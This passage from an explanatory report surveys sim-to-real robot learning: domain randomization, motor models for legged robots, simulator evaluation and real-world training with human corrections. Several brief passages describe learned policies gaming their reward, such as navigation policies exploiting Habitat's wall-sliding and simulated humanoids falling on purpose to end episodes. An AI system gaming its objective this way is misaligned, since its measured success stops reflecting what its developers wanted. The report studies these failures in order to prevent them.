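### Learning about the cube while holding it

Akkaya and colleagues believed that the variety of simulators had forced the policy to learn a general procedure for working out the physics of the cube it held, because a network of limited size could not memorize a separate solution for each simulator. They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each.

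The first flip was the slowest, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds, 1.6 seconds faster than the first. When the team erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, the next flip took longer, and the times then fell again. Changing the physics without erasing the memory caused more failures than erasing the memory, probably because the policy kept acting on what it had learned about the old physics. When the team disabled a random joint partway through, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell, but the policy never did as well as in trials where the joint was disabled from the start.

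The team also trained a small network to predict physical properties from the policy's memory. At the start of a trial, its predictions were no better than chance. Within seconds, it correctly classified the cube as larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time. Its accuracy for the cube's mass stayed between 50% and 60%, perhaps because mass matters less when a hand turns the cube slowly.

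Adapting this way carries a safety risk, because the policy learns how a real cube behaves by handling it, which is a form of real-world exploration. In simulation, the failure rate was highest during the first few flips, and the team had the impression that the real hand also dropped the cube more often early on. A dropped cube is easy to pick up, but a robot that adapted this way while carrying a full glass would risk dropping it in the first few seconds.

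The team also disturbed the real hand in ways that training had not included. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still completed several flips and turns in each case. These tests suggest that its robustness extends somewhat beyond the randomized parameters, but the team did not measure how often it failed. Some of the disturbances also resembled variations in its training. A glove, for instance, mostly changes friction and finger shape.

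### When randomization comes with a guarantee

The coupling bound in the first section compares one simulator with reality. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, analysed training on a family of simulators. Each episode uses one of M simulators, chosen at random, and training finds the policy with the highest average return over all of them. They measure the policy's shortfall, the difference between its real return and the best return any policy could achieve in reality, rather than G.

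They make two main assumptions. One of the M simulators must match reality exactly, and in every simulator the agent must be able to get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. Over H steps, the shortfall is then at most of the order of

D × √(M³ × H × log(MH)).

Since this grows roughly with the square root of H, the loss per step shrinks towards zero over a long run. The proof relies on comparing the trained policy with a simpler one:

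1. Suppose some policy B falls short of the best possible return by at most C in every simulator.
2. B's average shortfall over the M simulators is then at most C. The trained policy has the highest average return of all policies, so its average shortfall is at most C too.
3. A shortfall cannot be negative. Even if the trained policy's entire shortfall fell in a single simulator, it would be at most M × C there, and reality is one of the simulators.

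A good B uses memory to rule out simulators. It starts by acting as if the most favourable simulator were the real one, and when its observations no longer fit that simulator, it moves on to the next. If the simulators differ clearly enough, B can choose actions that tell them apart, and its loss then grows even more slowly. A policy without memory cannot rule out simulators, so in the worst case it keeps losing reward at the same rate for ever.

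The result explains why the method can work, but it doesn't predict how well. With 100 simulators and D = 10, and ignoring the unspecified constant factor, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until H reaches about 2.6 billion steps, which would take the hand more than six years at 12.5 actions per second. Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to continuous ranges, where the bound depends on the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality. Widening the ranges makes them more likely to include reality, but it can also make simulators close to reality rarer in training. In OpenAI's experiments, wider ranges helped throughout, so this worst-case drawback did not outweigh the benefit there.

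The second assumption rules out irreversible mistakes, and Chen and colleagues show that the guarantee fails without it. Their example can be pictured as M doors, one leading to endless reward and the rest to dead ends. Each simulator puts the reward behind a different door. The agent knows all the simulators but can find out which one it is in only by going through a door, and it can't come back. Memory doesn't help because the agent observes nothing informative before it chooses. It can only guess, and with ten doors it guesses wrong 90% of the time.

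This is the situation in which safe exploration needs a guarantee. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover faced the same situation at the crater with two ramps. Even the Rubik's Cube task breaks the assumption, because the hand cannot pick up a cube it has dropped on the floor.

### What an average can hide

A policy with the highest average return across simulators may be too cautious for the real world. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions, 405 simulators and 100 steps. The first action always gives a reward of 1/2 per step. The second gives 1 in one simulator and less than 1/4 in all the others. Trying the second action once loses at least 1/4 in each of those 404 simulators, or 101 in total, and can gain at most 50 in the favourable one, so the trained policy never tries it. If reality matches the favourable simulator, the policy gets only half of the available reward.

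The same arithmetic can also produce a risky policy. Suppose a shortcut gains 1 point in 99 versions of a simulator and loses 50 points in the one where the floor is wet. Its average gain is still positive, so training favours the shortcut unless the policy can recognise the wet floor in time. Domain randomization in its usual form doesn't specifically protect against the worst version. Robust control, an older branch of engineering, plans for the worst case within stated limits, which usually lowers average performance somewhat.

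Results on the real hand can also vary widely. In ten trials with the block, OpenAI's best policy reached the maximum of 50 turns four times, but four other trials ended after 13 turns or fewer. In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual practice of running one version of the simulation per episode is a weakness, because the policy is trained on only one possible result of each action. Their method, which they used to train a robot to catch objects, runs a set of versions side by side. As few as ten are enough to make the policy favour actions that work across several outcomes.

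There is also a statistical problem, because training sees only the n versions of the simulator that it happens to draw. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting error as a simulation optimization bias:

b = E[ best average return over n sampled versions ] − best average return over all versions.

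The bias is never negative, so the score on the training versions tends to be too optimistic. In their illustration, a person lands at random on Mars or Venus, sits in a catapult and must set its spring to be thrown as low as possible on average. The planets differ in gravity and in their springs. Someone who has sampled only Mars can find a setting that gives a height of exactly zero there and conclude that the problem is solved, but the same setting launches them into the air on Venus.

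Drawing more versions of the simulation reduces the bias. Muratore and colleagues estimate the remaining error to decide when to stop training. Their policies balanced a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart in the real world without further training. But the estimate is valid only if the real world is a draw from the same distribution as the simulated versions.

Even with randomization, OpenAI's team had to measure the real hand, though the policy never trained on it. They recorded how the hand's joints responded to commands and used the data to correct the simulator, a step known as system identification. On a simplified cube, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 turns over ten real trials, and one trained in the corrected simulator averaged 14.3.

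### Protection against the variations on the list

For safety, the most important of these assumptions is that reality lies within the family of randomized simulations. OpenAI's policy was trained with slippery cubes, heavy cubes, delayed commands and noisy sensors because the team had listed those variations. The list did not include people's fingers, and wider ranges could not have added them, as with the stairs in the previous section. Better performance on an unfamiliar cube is therefore not evidence that the policy would act cautiously around people.

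The reward didn't account for damage to the hand either, and the team protected it largely through engineering outside the policy. They manually limited each motor's torque, which prevented breakages better than their automated methods. They also redesigned parts of the wrist and fingers so that the tendons lasted several times longer, and added monitoring that detected broken tendons in real time.

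### Current practice

Domain randomization remains common in robotics, usually combined with careful measurement. *ADEPT* (2026), a training method for dexterous robots, widens its randomization ranges whenever the success rate passes a threshold, much as ADR did. It varies an object's mass from half to three times its normal value. *SimVLA* (2026) applies randomization to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Its simulated kitchens vary in cabinet height, handle position, and the mass and colour of objects.

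Other teams choose narrow ranges when they know the task well. For inserting a peg into a hole, *Beyond Binary* (2026) varies the peg's mass only between 30 and 40 grams, whereas OpenAI eventually varied the mass of its simulated Rubik's Cube between 36 and 158 grams. Narrow ranges make learning easier, but the trained robot is less likely to handle a different peg.

Which parameters to vary can matter more than how many. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), varying the camera position and table height improved real-world success more than varying the background, lighting or clutter on the table. Like the delays and sensor noise in Peng and colleagues' work, these two useful variations were not the most visible ones. Varying all five parameters worked best.

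There is still no standard method for choosing the randomization ranges. *DexSim2Real* (2026) notes that DeXtreme, a later robot-hand project, again needed extensive manual tuning, while a system called DrEureka has a language model propose the ranges. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the visual randomization of DextrAH-RGB, a 2025 project, and uses 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures. It bases its ranges on rough judgements of what was plausible and leaves open whether narrower or wider ones would work better.

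The method has also spread to software. Zhou and colleagues, whose fault tests appear in the first section, train language-model agents on tool-use tasks with deliberate disturbances. Misspelled requests correspond to sensor noise, temporary service errors to unreliable motors, and irrelevant tools to clutter on the table.

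## Legged robots: correcting the simulator with real measurements

Domain randomization leaves the simulator's errors in place and trains the policy to tolerate them. Engineers can also measure the real machine and correct the errors that matter most. Walking robots are a demanding test of this approach, because a small error in timing or force can make a robot fall within a step.

### ANYmal and its motors

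ANYmal is a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich that weighs about 32 kg. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained it in simulation to walk, run and get up after a fall.

Most of the robot was easy to simulate because its legs are stiff links on good bearings, and standard mechanics predicts their motion well. The team estimated the masses from design files that left out cables and electronics, so they expected errors of up to about 20% and allowed for them by training on 30 randomized versions of the robot.

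The simulator's main weakness was its model of the motors. When the policy outputs a target joint angle, software converts it into a torque, then a current, then a voltage. The motor drives a set of gears, the gears load a spring, and the spring moves the joint. These stages add delays, and sensors cannot measure some of the quantities involved. An idealised simulator leaves out these stages, so the motor delivers the commanded torque at once.

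A policy trained on that assumption can make a real robot shake. Suppose a leg swings too far forward and the policy commands a backward push. If the push arrives late, the leg may already be moving back, and the push can send it too far back. The next correction is late too, so the swings can grow.

An earlier team had described these motors with equations that contained nearly a hundred parameters. Hwangbo and colleagues used a neural network instead:

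1. A simple hand-written program moved the robot's feet up and down at 1 to 25 cycles per second, while people pushed the robot about. The team recorded each joint's speed, its torque, and the difference between its requested and actual angle. All 12 motors are identical, so less than four minutes of recording gave more than a million samples.
2. They trained a small network to predict the torque from the speeds and angle errors at that moment, 0.01 seconds earlier and 0.02 seconds earlier. The short history helps the network to infer what the sensors cannot measure.
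3. They put the network into the simulator in place of the motors. At each step the policy requests angles, the network predicts the torques, and the physics engine computes how the body moves.
4. They trained the walking policy in this simulator for nine simulated days, which took four hours on a desktop computer, and copied it to the robot.

While the real robot walked under trained policies, the network's torque predictions were off by 0.97 newton metres on average, compared with 5.74 for the idealised motor model. The motors can produce up to 40 newton metres.

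To see how much this mattered, the team trained two more policies in the same way, one with idealised motors and one with motors modelled by equations they had tuned for more than a week. On the real robot, neither policy could take a step without falling, and the legs shook violently. With the motor network, ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, compared with 1.58 in simulation. This was 25% faster than its previous record. It also got up from all nine fallen positions the team tried, including one that was almost upside down.

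Because only the motor model changed, the result is strong evidence that the motors caused the failures, but it does not show that simulation scores had become reliable in general. Hwangbo and colleagues also found that policies whose networks used different activation functions (the curve each artificial neuron applies to its input) could score alike in simulation but perform very differently on the robot.

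### Walking on ground the simulator lacked

The 2019 policies walked on flat laboratory floors. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues kept the learned motor model and took ANYmal outdoors. Their controller is blind, using only the joint sensors and a sensor for the body's tilt and motion.

Training a blind policy directly by trial and error failed, so they used a teacher and a student. The teacher is a policy that exists only in simulation, where it receives the exact shape of the ground, the friction and the forces on the feet. The student receives only a history of what the real sensors would measure, and it learns to imitate the teacher by minimising

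(teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's summary of the ground − student's summary)².

During this stage, the student controls the simulated robot and the teacher provides the correct action for each situation the robot gets into, so the training data include the student's own mistakes. An algorithm also adjusts the terrain so that the robot makes good progress between 50% and 90% of the time.

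The simulated ground was always rigid, yet the real robots walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and running water, partly because the student had learned general reactions. When a front foot caught on a step, the robot lifted it to as much as 22.5 cm on the next swing, compared with about 13 cm in normal walking. This reaction depends on the difference between the leg's actual movement and the movement the policy requested, so it can also work when the obstacle is a root or a loose board. Robots also climbed steps while carrying a 10 kg load that the simulator had never included.

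The controller then drove two robots in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which nobody may touch the robots during a mission. It completed four 60-minute missions without a failure. This is impressive for a legged robot, but four missions are too few to show that the controller is reliable. A controller that failed in half of all missions would still complete four in a row one time in sixteen.

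Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, did not measure the motors. They used the A1, a cheaper 12 kg robot, and trained a policy that receives eight numbers summarising the load, friction, motor strength and terrain. In simulation, a network computes these numbers from the true values. On the real robot, a second network estimates the eight numbers from the last half-second of movement. The difference between the commanded and actual leg movements gives information about the load and the ground. The method is a fast form of system identification that runs while the robot walks.

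Across varied simulated conditions, the policy succeeded in 73.5% of trials, close to the 76.2% of a policy that received the true values. Without the second network, success fell to 52.1%. The policy ran on the real A1 without a calibrated simulator or further training. The robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of attempts and walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70%, though its training had included no stairs. The A1 may also be easier to simulate than ANYmal because it has no springs between its motors and joints.

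The real-world tests were small, with five indoor trials per task for each method. To avoid damaging the robot, Kumar and colleagues ran only two of these trials when a method failed badly, and left most of the competing methods out of the real-world comparison.

Real data can also correct a simulator after a policy has begun to work. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues did this with Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich. They recorded real flights, modelled how these differed from the simulation, and trained the policy further in the corrected simulator. Swift beat human champions in races in June 2022.

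### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

Two-legged robots are harder still, because their long chains of joints amplify small errors, but adaptation works on them to some extent. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) reports that Cassie, a life-sized pair of robot legs, walked on foam and slippery ground without calibration or real-world training. The method required an extra training stage in which the policy used the second network's imperfect estimates instead of the true values.

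Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, still name motors as a primary reason that policies which look stable in simulation fail on hardware. The current i in an electric motor follows

L × (rate of change of i) = v − R × i − k × ω,

where v is the applied voltage, ω is the motor's speed, and L, R and k are constants of the motor. Torque is proportional to current. Since L is not zero, the current takes time to build up, and the term k × ω means that a fast-spinning motor has less voltage left to produce torque. A simulator that ignores this encourages abrupt, badly timed movements. Contact is the other main problem, because small errors in the friction or stiffness of the ground change the forces on the feet and the timing of each step.

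Recent experience with real humanoids is similar. In *AGILE*, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) present an open-source training system for humanoids and test it on two commercial robots, the Unitree G1 and Booster T1. They report that walking, standing up after a fall, dancing and other skills transferred to the real robots. The main failures during development came from the motor models, contact, and policies that requested movements too abrupt for real motors. They addressed these by randomizing the simulator and penalizing jerky commands.

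But it's hard to judge how well the skills transferred to the real robots. The team had no motion-capture system, so it assessed the robots by eye and counted a skill as transferred if the robot completed it stably. The published measurements of walking accuracy come from MuJoCo, a second physics simulator, and the 90% success rate for picking up and placing objects comes from 100 simulated trials.

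Testing in a second simulator can expose a policy that relies on a quirk of the first, but not errors that both simulators share, such as the same wrong assumption about a motor. Judging by eye can also miss problems. The G1 performed its dance with or without one of the penalties on jerky commands, so both versions passed, but without the penalty its motors oscillated audibly.

Some teams correct humanoid simulators with real data. Zhao and colleagues mention ASAP, which uses recordings from real robots to learn a correction to the simulated robot's actions, so that simulated and real movements match more closely.

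### Robots that slid along walls

The failures described so far came from simulators that were too simple. A policy can also learn to exploit a simulator's flaw, as Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) showed in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They studied Habitat, a simulator in which virtual robots navigate scanned buildings. It was used in a public competition that year.

When a robot hit a wall in the Habitat simulator, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Many video games do the same because it makes characters easier to steer. Policies learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them, but a real robot's bump sensors stop it when it touches a wall. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, so some routes appeared to cut through walls and be shorter than the shortest possible path.

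To measure the damage, Kadian and colleagues scanned a real room with cardboard obstacles and ran nine policies in both the room and its virtual copy. The real half took 40.5 hours. For each policy i they had a simulated score sᵢ and a real score rᵢ, and they computed the correlation

Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²],

where s̄ and r̄ are the averages over the nine policies. A value of 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and a value near 0 means that simulated scores are no help in predicting real ones. This differs from the sim-to-real gap. If every policy did exactly 20 points worse in reality, the gap would be 20 points but the correlation would be 1, and a developer could still pick the best policy in simulation.

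| | Sliding allowed | Sliding switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order for path efficiency, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

With sliding allowed, almost every policy reached its goal nearly every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. Turning sliding off made the simulation predict real performance much better, but the exact figures are uncertain. With nine policies, a correlation of 0.844 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.97. The team also chose the best of 22 simulator settings using the same real runs and did not check the choice on new policies.

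Sliding harmed testing more clearly than training. Among the policies that used only a colour camera, the one trained with sliding had the best path efficiency in the real room, at 0.61, compared with 0.33 and 0.44 for the other two. Those two had also trained with random errors in their movements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sliding.

The success measure was also weak on safety. A run counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal, and the team set the limit at 40 collisions, so a robot could hit obstacles dozens of times and still succeed. Even with a perfect correlation on this measure, a developer would not have known which policy hit obstacles least often.

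### When more realism does not help

Later comparisons support matching the simulator to the real test. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between results on real robots and results on a general set of simulated tasks, so policies that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. With simulations that mirrored the real set-up, the correlation was 0.895. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 using a simulation that reproduced a real test booth, including its light sources. But when putting a spoon in a bowl, a robot succeeded in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones and went about the task differently in each, so similar scores can come from different behaviour.

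Extra detail can also make a simulator worse. Kadian and colleagues had a model of the random errors in their robot's movements, based on motion-capture measurements, but their simulator predicted reality best with that model switched off. They suspected the model did not match conditions in their room.

In 2022 Joanne Truong, who had worked on the wall-sliding study, and her team trained navigation policies for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, in a simulator that moved the robot's body directly to where the policy sent it, without simulating the legs. These policies did better on the real robot than policies trained with simulated legs. Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, call the finding counter-intuitive.

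This finding is compatible with the ANYmal result because the two policies controlled different things. ANYmal's policy controlled the joints, so errors in the motor model affected every action. Truong's policies only chose where to go, and Spot's built-in controller handled the legs. Simulating the legs slowed training down and gave the policy inaccurate physics to adapt to. Engineers therefore need to simulate accurately whatever the policy controls directly, but can often leave out what another reliable system handles.

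Omitting hazards from a simulator is riskier than omitting other details. Chua and colleagues ran a search program on a real Spot robot, which had to find objects such as a fridge or a laptop on a university floor. The robot succeeded in 45.5% of 66 trials, against 53.9% in the published simulation tests, which used different buildings and fewer kinds of object. In two trials the operator stopped the robot as it tried to walk through a glass wall, and in five it entered an off-limits area. Excluding these seven trials shrinks the difference in success rate from 8.4 to 3.1 percentage points, which makes the simulation look more accurate, but they are the trials that matter most for safety.

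### The real data behind "simulation-only" robots

Several of these policies trained only in simulation, but most of the projects still needed real data. ANYmal needed four minutes of motor recordings, and Lee and colleagues reused the resulting motor model. Swift needed recorded flights. Hwangbo and colleagues also relaxed a limit on joint speed in the getting-up policy after its first trials on the robot, and the policy succeeded every time only after that change. Kumar and colleagues come closest to using no real data in training, but their robot collects real data whenever it walks.

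This required little dangerous exploration, because a hand-written program, rather than a half-trained policy, moved ANYmal's feet during the recordings. The result supports the 2016 proposal, since a few minutes of safe measurement made the simulator accurate enough for the falls to happen there instead of on the real robot. But the method works only where engineers can safely measure the relevant behaviour, such as how a motor responds to a command. It would not work for collisions between a robot and a child, because engineers cannot collect a million samples of them.

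Falling is also an unusually easy kind of harm to train against. Physics engines simulate it well, it happens constantly in early training, and designers penalise it directly. In early laboratory tests, a humanoid often hangs from an overhead safety line, so a fall does little damage and everyone sees it. The penalty can still fail. Zhao and colleagues warn that simulated robots sometimes learn to fall on purpose, because a fall ends the episode and so stops the other penalties. Hwangbo and colleagues needed about a week to develop the getting-up policy, largely because it was difficult to account for concerns such as hard impacts and collisions with fragile parts in the score.

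A low fall rate shows that a robot can keep its balance, but that is only a small part of behaving safely. Lee and colleagues point out that their blind robot will walk off a cliff if commanded to. Harm to bystanders is harder to test than falling because it should be rare, and researchers can't let it happen repeatedly to measure its rate. Kumar and colleagues cut their trials short even to protect a 12 kg robot.

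## Robots that learn by trial and error without a simulator

Some robots practise in the real world from the start. Their data come from the actual motors, cameras and objects, so researchers don't have to model friction or measure a motor's delay. But every mistake happens to a real machine, so they need ways to limit the damage.

### From grasping arms to walking robots

In 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google had between 6 and 14 robot arms practise picking objects out of bins. The arms made more than 800,000 attempts over two months. A neural network learned to predict whether a gripper movement would end in a successful grasp, and the system used these predictions to select each arm's next movement. A failed attempt wasted only a few seconds, because the object usually stayed in the bin.

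QT-Opt, a 2018 project by Google and the University of California, Berkeley, turned this into full reinforcement learning. Its network estimated the long-term value of each movement, so the arm could learn to push objects apart before grasping one. The team trained the policy on 580,000 real grasps by seven robots, and it succeeded in 96% of test grasps, according to Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026), in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*.

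Walking is harder on the hardware because a robot that is learning to walk falls constantly. In 2022, two teams trained the A1, the 12 kg robot from the previous section, to walk without a physics engine. In *A Walk in the Park*, Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Levine trained it with about 20 minutes of real-world practice. In *DayDreamer*, Philipp Wu and colleagues started the robot on its back, and within an hour it had learned to roll over, stand and walk. DayDreamer did use a kind of simulator, because it learned a world model from the robot's experience and practised inside it, but the robot still had to explore the real world to supply the data.

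*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2 kg robot with four 3D-printed legs, built to learn by trial and error without a simulator. It learned to walk in about an hour with two quite different algorithms, and with the simpler one it reached 2 to 4 cm per second in all five trials.

The robot's design provides much of the protection. Its legs cannot hit each other, and its motors are large for its size. For one algorithm, the team restricted each knee to a range of 20 degrees and each hip to 45. They also cut the opening phase of purely random movement to about four minutes, partly because such movement can damage the robot. The task needs no reset, because whenever the robot leaves a circle of 30 cm radius, the reward changes direction and the robot earns points by walking back. Even so, people had to untangle it from its cables. One leg broke during the experiments,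 and the team repaired it within ten minutes.

### How HIL-SERL trains a robot arm

Tasks that need precision are harder to learn this way, because random movements almost never succeed. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) solved several such tasks in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* by having a person help during training. One task for their system, HIL-SERL, was to push a memory card into a computer's motherboard. Slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it partly out of its slot.

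1. An operator steers the arm with a 3D mouse and records roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes. A small network, the reward classifier, learns from these to judge from camera images whether the card is in place. It was 97% accurate on this task. During training, the robot receives a reward when the classifier detects success and nothing otherwise.
2. The operator records 20 demonstrations of the whole task, which go into a demonstration store.
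3. The policy takes control of the arm and chooses a small movement ten times a second. A second store keeps the results.
4. Another network learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the future reward from taking action a in state s. Each training batch draws half its data from each store and moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ × Q(s′, a′). Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action that the current policy would choose there. Training also shifts the policy towards actions with a high Q, while keeping some randomness for exploration.
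5. The operator watches and takes over when the arm gets stuck or heads for a state from which it cannot recover. These corrections go into both stores, while the policy's own actions go only into the second. The operator intervenes less as the policy improves.

The update in step 4 is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose. Demonstrations, corrections and old attempts therefore all remain useful, which is a large part of why the robot needs so little practice.

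The discount factor γ was 0.97 for this task, so a reward ten steps away is worth 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, of its full value, and one fifty steps away is worth about 0.22. Faster insertions therefore score higher. The trained policy took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 8.3 seconds for a policy trained only by imitation on a matching amount of human demonstration and correction.

This score does not penalize pushing too hard. Instead, an *impedance controller*, a program between the policy and the motors, limits the force. The policy sets a target position, and the controller makes the arm behave as if a spring were pulling it there. Ignoring damping, the force equals the spring's stiffness times the distance to the target. The controller also limits that distance, which caps the force. If the stiffness were 1,000 newtons per metre and the distance limit were 1 cm, the arm could push with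 at most 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar.

The card policy needed 32,000 steps, which took a little under an hour of movement and an hour and a half in total. Luo and colleagues trained policies for twelve tasks in all, including fitting a car dashboard and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Most policies took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, but the one for fitting a timing belt took six. Every policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials, while the imitation policies succeeded in 49.7% on average. The computer started after the robot assembled the motherboard, so the practice had not ruined the delicate parts.

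A policy that succeeds a hundred times in a row could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. The conditions were also controlled. In the card task, the arm's starting position varied by only a few centimetres, and Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured settings.

With neither demonstrations nor human corrections, the policy never succeeded at any of the three tasks the team tested this way. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted the card in 48% of trials and never fitted the dashboard, but always flipped an object in a pan. For the first two tasks, the person's corrections prevented bad mistakes and were also the reason the robot learned quickly.

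### Practice on top of a pretrained model

HIL-SERL learns each task from scratch and is still a common baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares it with newer methods on five real tasks, again starting from 20 demonstrations. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes a shift towards using human corrections to improve vision-language-action models, which have already learned general skills from large robot datasets.

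The company Physical Intelligence first trained one such model, π∗0.6, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). It then gave the model demonstrations of a particular task, such as making espresso, and had it practise on real robots. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes took over to correct a mistake.

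A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The system uses these predictions to calculate each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in ten, so the advantage is 10. During training, each action comes with a text label that tells the policy whether its advantage is positive or negative, and human corrections always count as positive. The policy can then learn from bad attempts without copying them. When the robot is put to work, engineers set the label to "positive".

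Two rounds of 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, without human corrections, raised the number of successes per hour by 50%. For assembling cardboard boxes, two rounds of practice, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections, doubled the number of boxes assembled per hour. If each attempt lasted the ten minutes allowed in tests, one of these rounds would take 160 robot-hours. On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) cites a successor, π0.7, which appeared in 2026.

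Amin and colleagues call their approach to exploration relatively naive. The robot mostly takes the actions it already estimates are best, and new behaviour comes from randomness in the policy and from people's corrections. This limits what the robot can discover, but it also makes practice safer, since a robot that already handles cups competently is unlikely to try throwing one. For convenience, the team retrains the system between batches of attempts instead of while the robot moves. This also lets engineers check each new policy before it controls a robot.

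The reward applies the same large penalty to every failed attempt, whether the robot spilled the coffee or ran out of time. The published success rates also combine these failures. For boxes, Amin and colleagues report that most failures were timeouts, but a café owner cannot tell from a 90% success rate alone how often the robot will spill hot liquid.

### The precautions and the harms they miss

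These projects combine several precautions, each of which depends on an assumption about the setting.

| Precaution | Example | Assumption | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on force and movement | HIL-SERL's controller, the Open Ant's joint ranges | Gentle movements in a known area are harmless | A light push that tips over hot coffee |
| Safe resets | A scripted return to the start, or a person who replaces the objects | Someone can restore the starting state | Anything irreversible, such as a burn |
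| Human takeover | HIL-SERL, π∗0.6 | The operator notices danger in time | Fast accidents and hidden damage |
| Action filters | DayDreamer's smoothing of motor commands | The danger lies in the commands the filter removes | A smooth movement in the wrong direction |
| Competent starting policy | π∗0.6 | New situations resemble the training data | A rare situation absent from the demonstrations |

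Reaction time limits human takeover. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react, and an arm moving at half a metre per second travels more than 12 cm in that time. Luo and colleagues did not use live corrections in the Jenga task because the whip moved too fast for them to be practical. For such fast tasks, the policy also commanded forces directly instead of setting a target for the spring-like controller. The most violent movements therefore had the least protection, which was acceptable because the object at risk was a tower of wooden blocks.

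An operator's rescue can also distort what the robot learns. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, because Q then becomes too high. Suppose the arm swings a card towards the edge of the motherboard and the operator steers it back and finishes the job. The data contain a dangerous swing followed by a reward, so Q may assign the swing a high value even though it could break the card without the operator there.

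Action filters range from simple smoothing, which protects motors from rapid changes in commands, to programs that block any action they predict will lead to an unsafe state. Predictive filters need a model of the robot and its surroundings, which can omit hazards just as a simulator can. If the model leaves out a glass on the table, the filter will let the arm hit it.

Other harms do not affect the score. HIL-SERL's reward classifier uses 128-by-128-pixel images to check only whether the task is complete, so a scratched board or a slightly bent pin may still count as a success. In robustness tests, people forced the gripper open and moved the motherboard during insertion, and the policy recovered by grasping again or following the slot. The recovery was impressive, but the tests measured only whether the robot finished the task, not how hard it pressed against a person's hand.

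### The same game learned in simulation and in reality

Researchers rarely train one agent in simulation and another in reality and then test both on the same real system. Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues did this with equipment that cost less than $400, excluding the computers. They were interested in the autonomous Internet of Things, in which software controls networks of sensors and machines, such as a building's heating, without a person. As a safe substitute for such a system, they used Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks.

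In the simulated version, the agent received the game's images directly, and the game waited for each action. In the real version, the agent watched another computer's screen through a camera and sent its actions through an emulated keyboard, while the game kept running. An intermediate version used the camera but still waited for the agent. The team trained one agent in each version with the same algorithm, for 10 million steps. They scored the agents as

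(agent's score − random player's score) / (average human's score − random player's score),

so 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average person. The figures below average the middle half of 100 test games.

| Where the agent trained | Training time | Score where it trained | Score in the real version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.3 days | 11.6 | 0.02 |
| Real version | 19.1 days | 0.49 | 0.49 |

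The simulation-trained agent fell from far above human level to almost random play. It did no better in the intermediate version, scoring 0.006 even though the game paused for it, while an agent trained in that version scored 0.65. The camera's images were slightly darker, blurrier and more distorted than the originals. This observation gap would hardly trouble a person, but it alone was enough to reduce the agent to almost random play.

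Training in the real world did not produce a robust agent either. When Zhou and colleagues moved the cropped camera picture up by five pixels, the agent's score fell from 0.49 to 0.02, because it had learned to play with one exact camera alignment. A robot trained on a real workbench could fail in the same way if someone knocked its camera. *Semantics-to-Contact* similarly criticizes recent human-in-the-loop methods for not explicitly addressing visual robustness.

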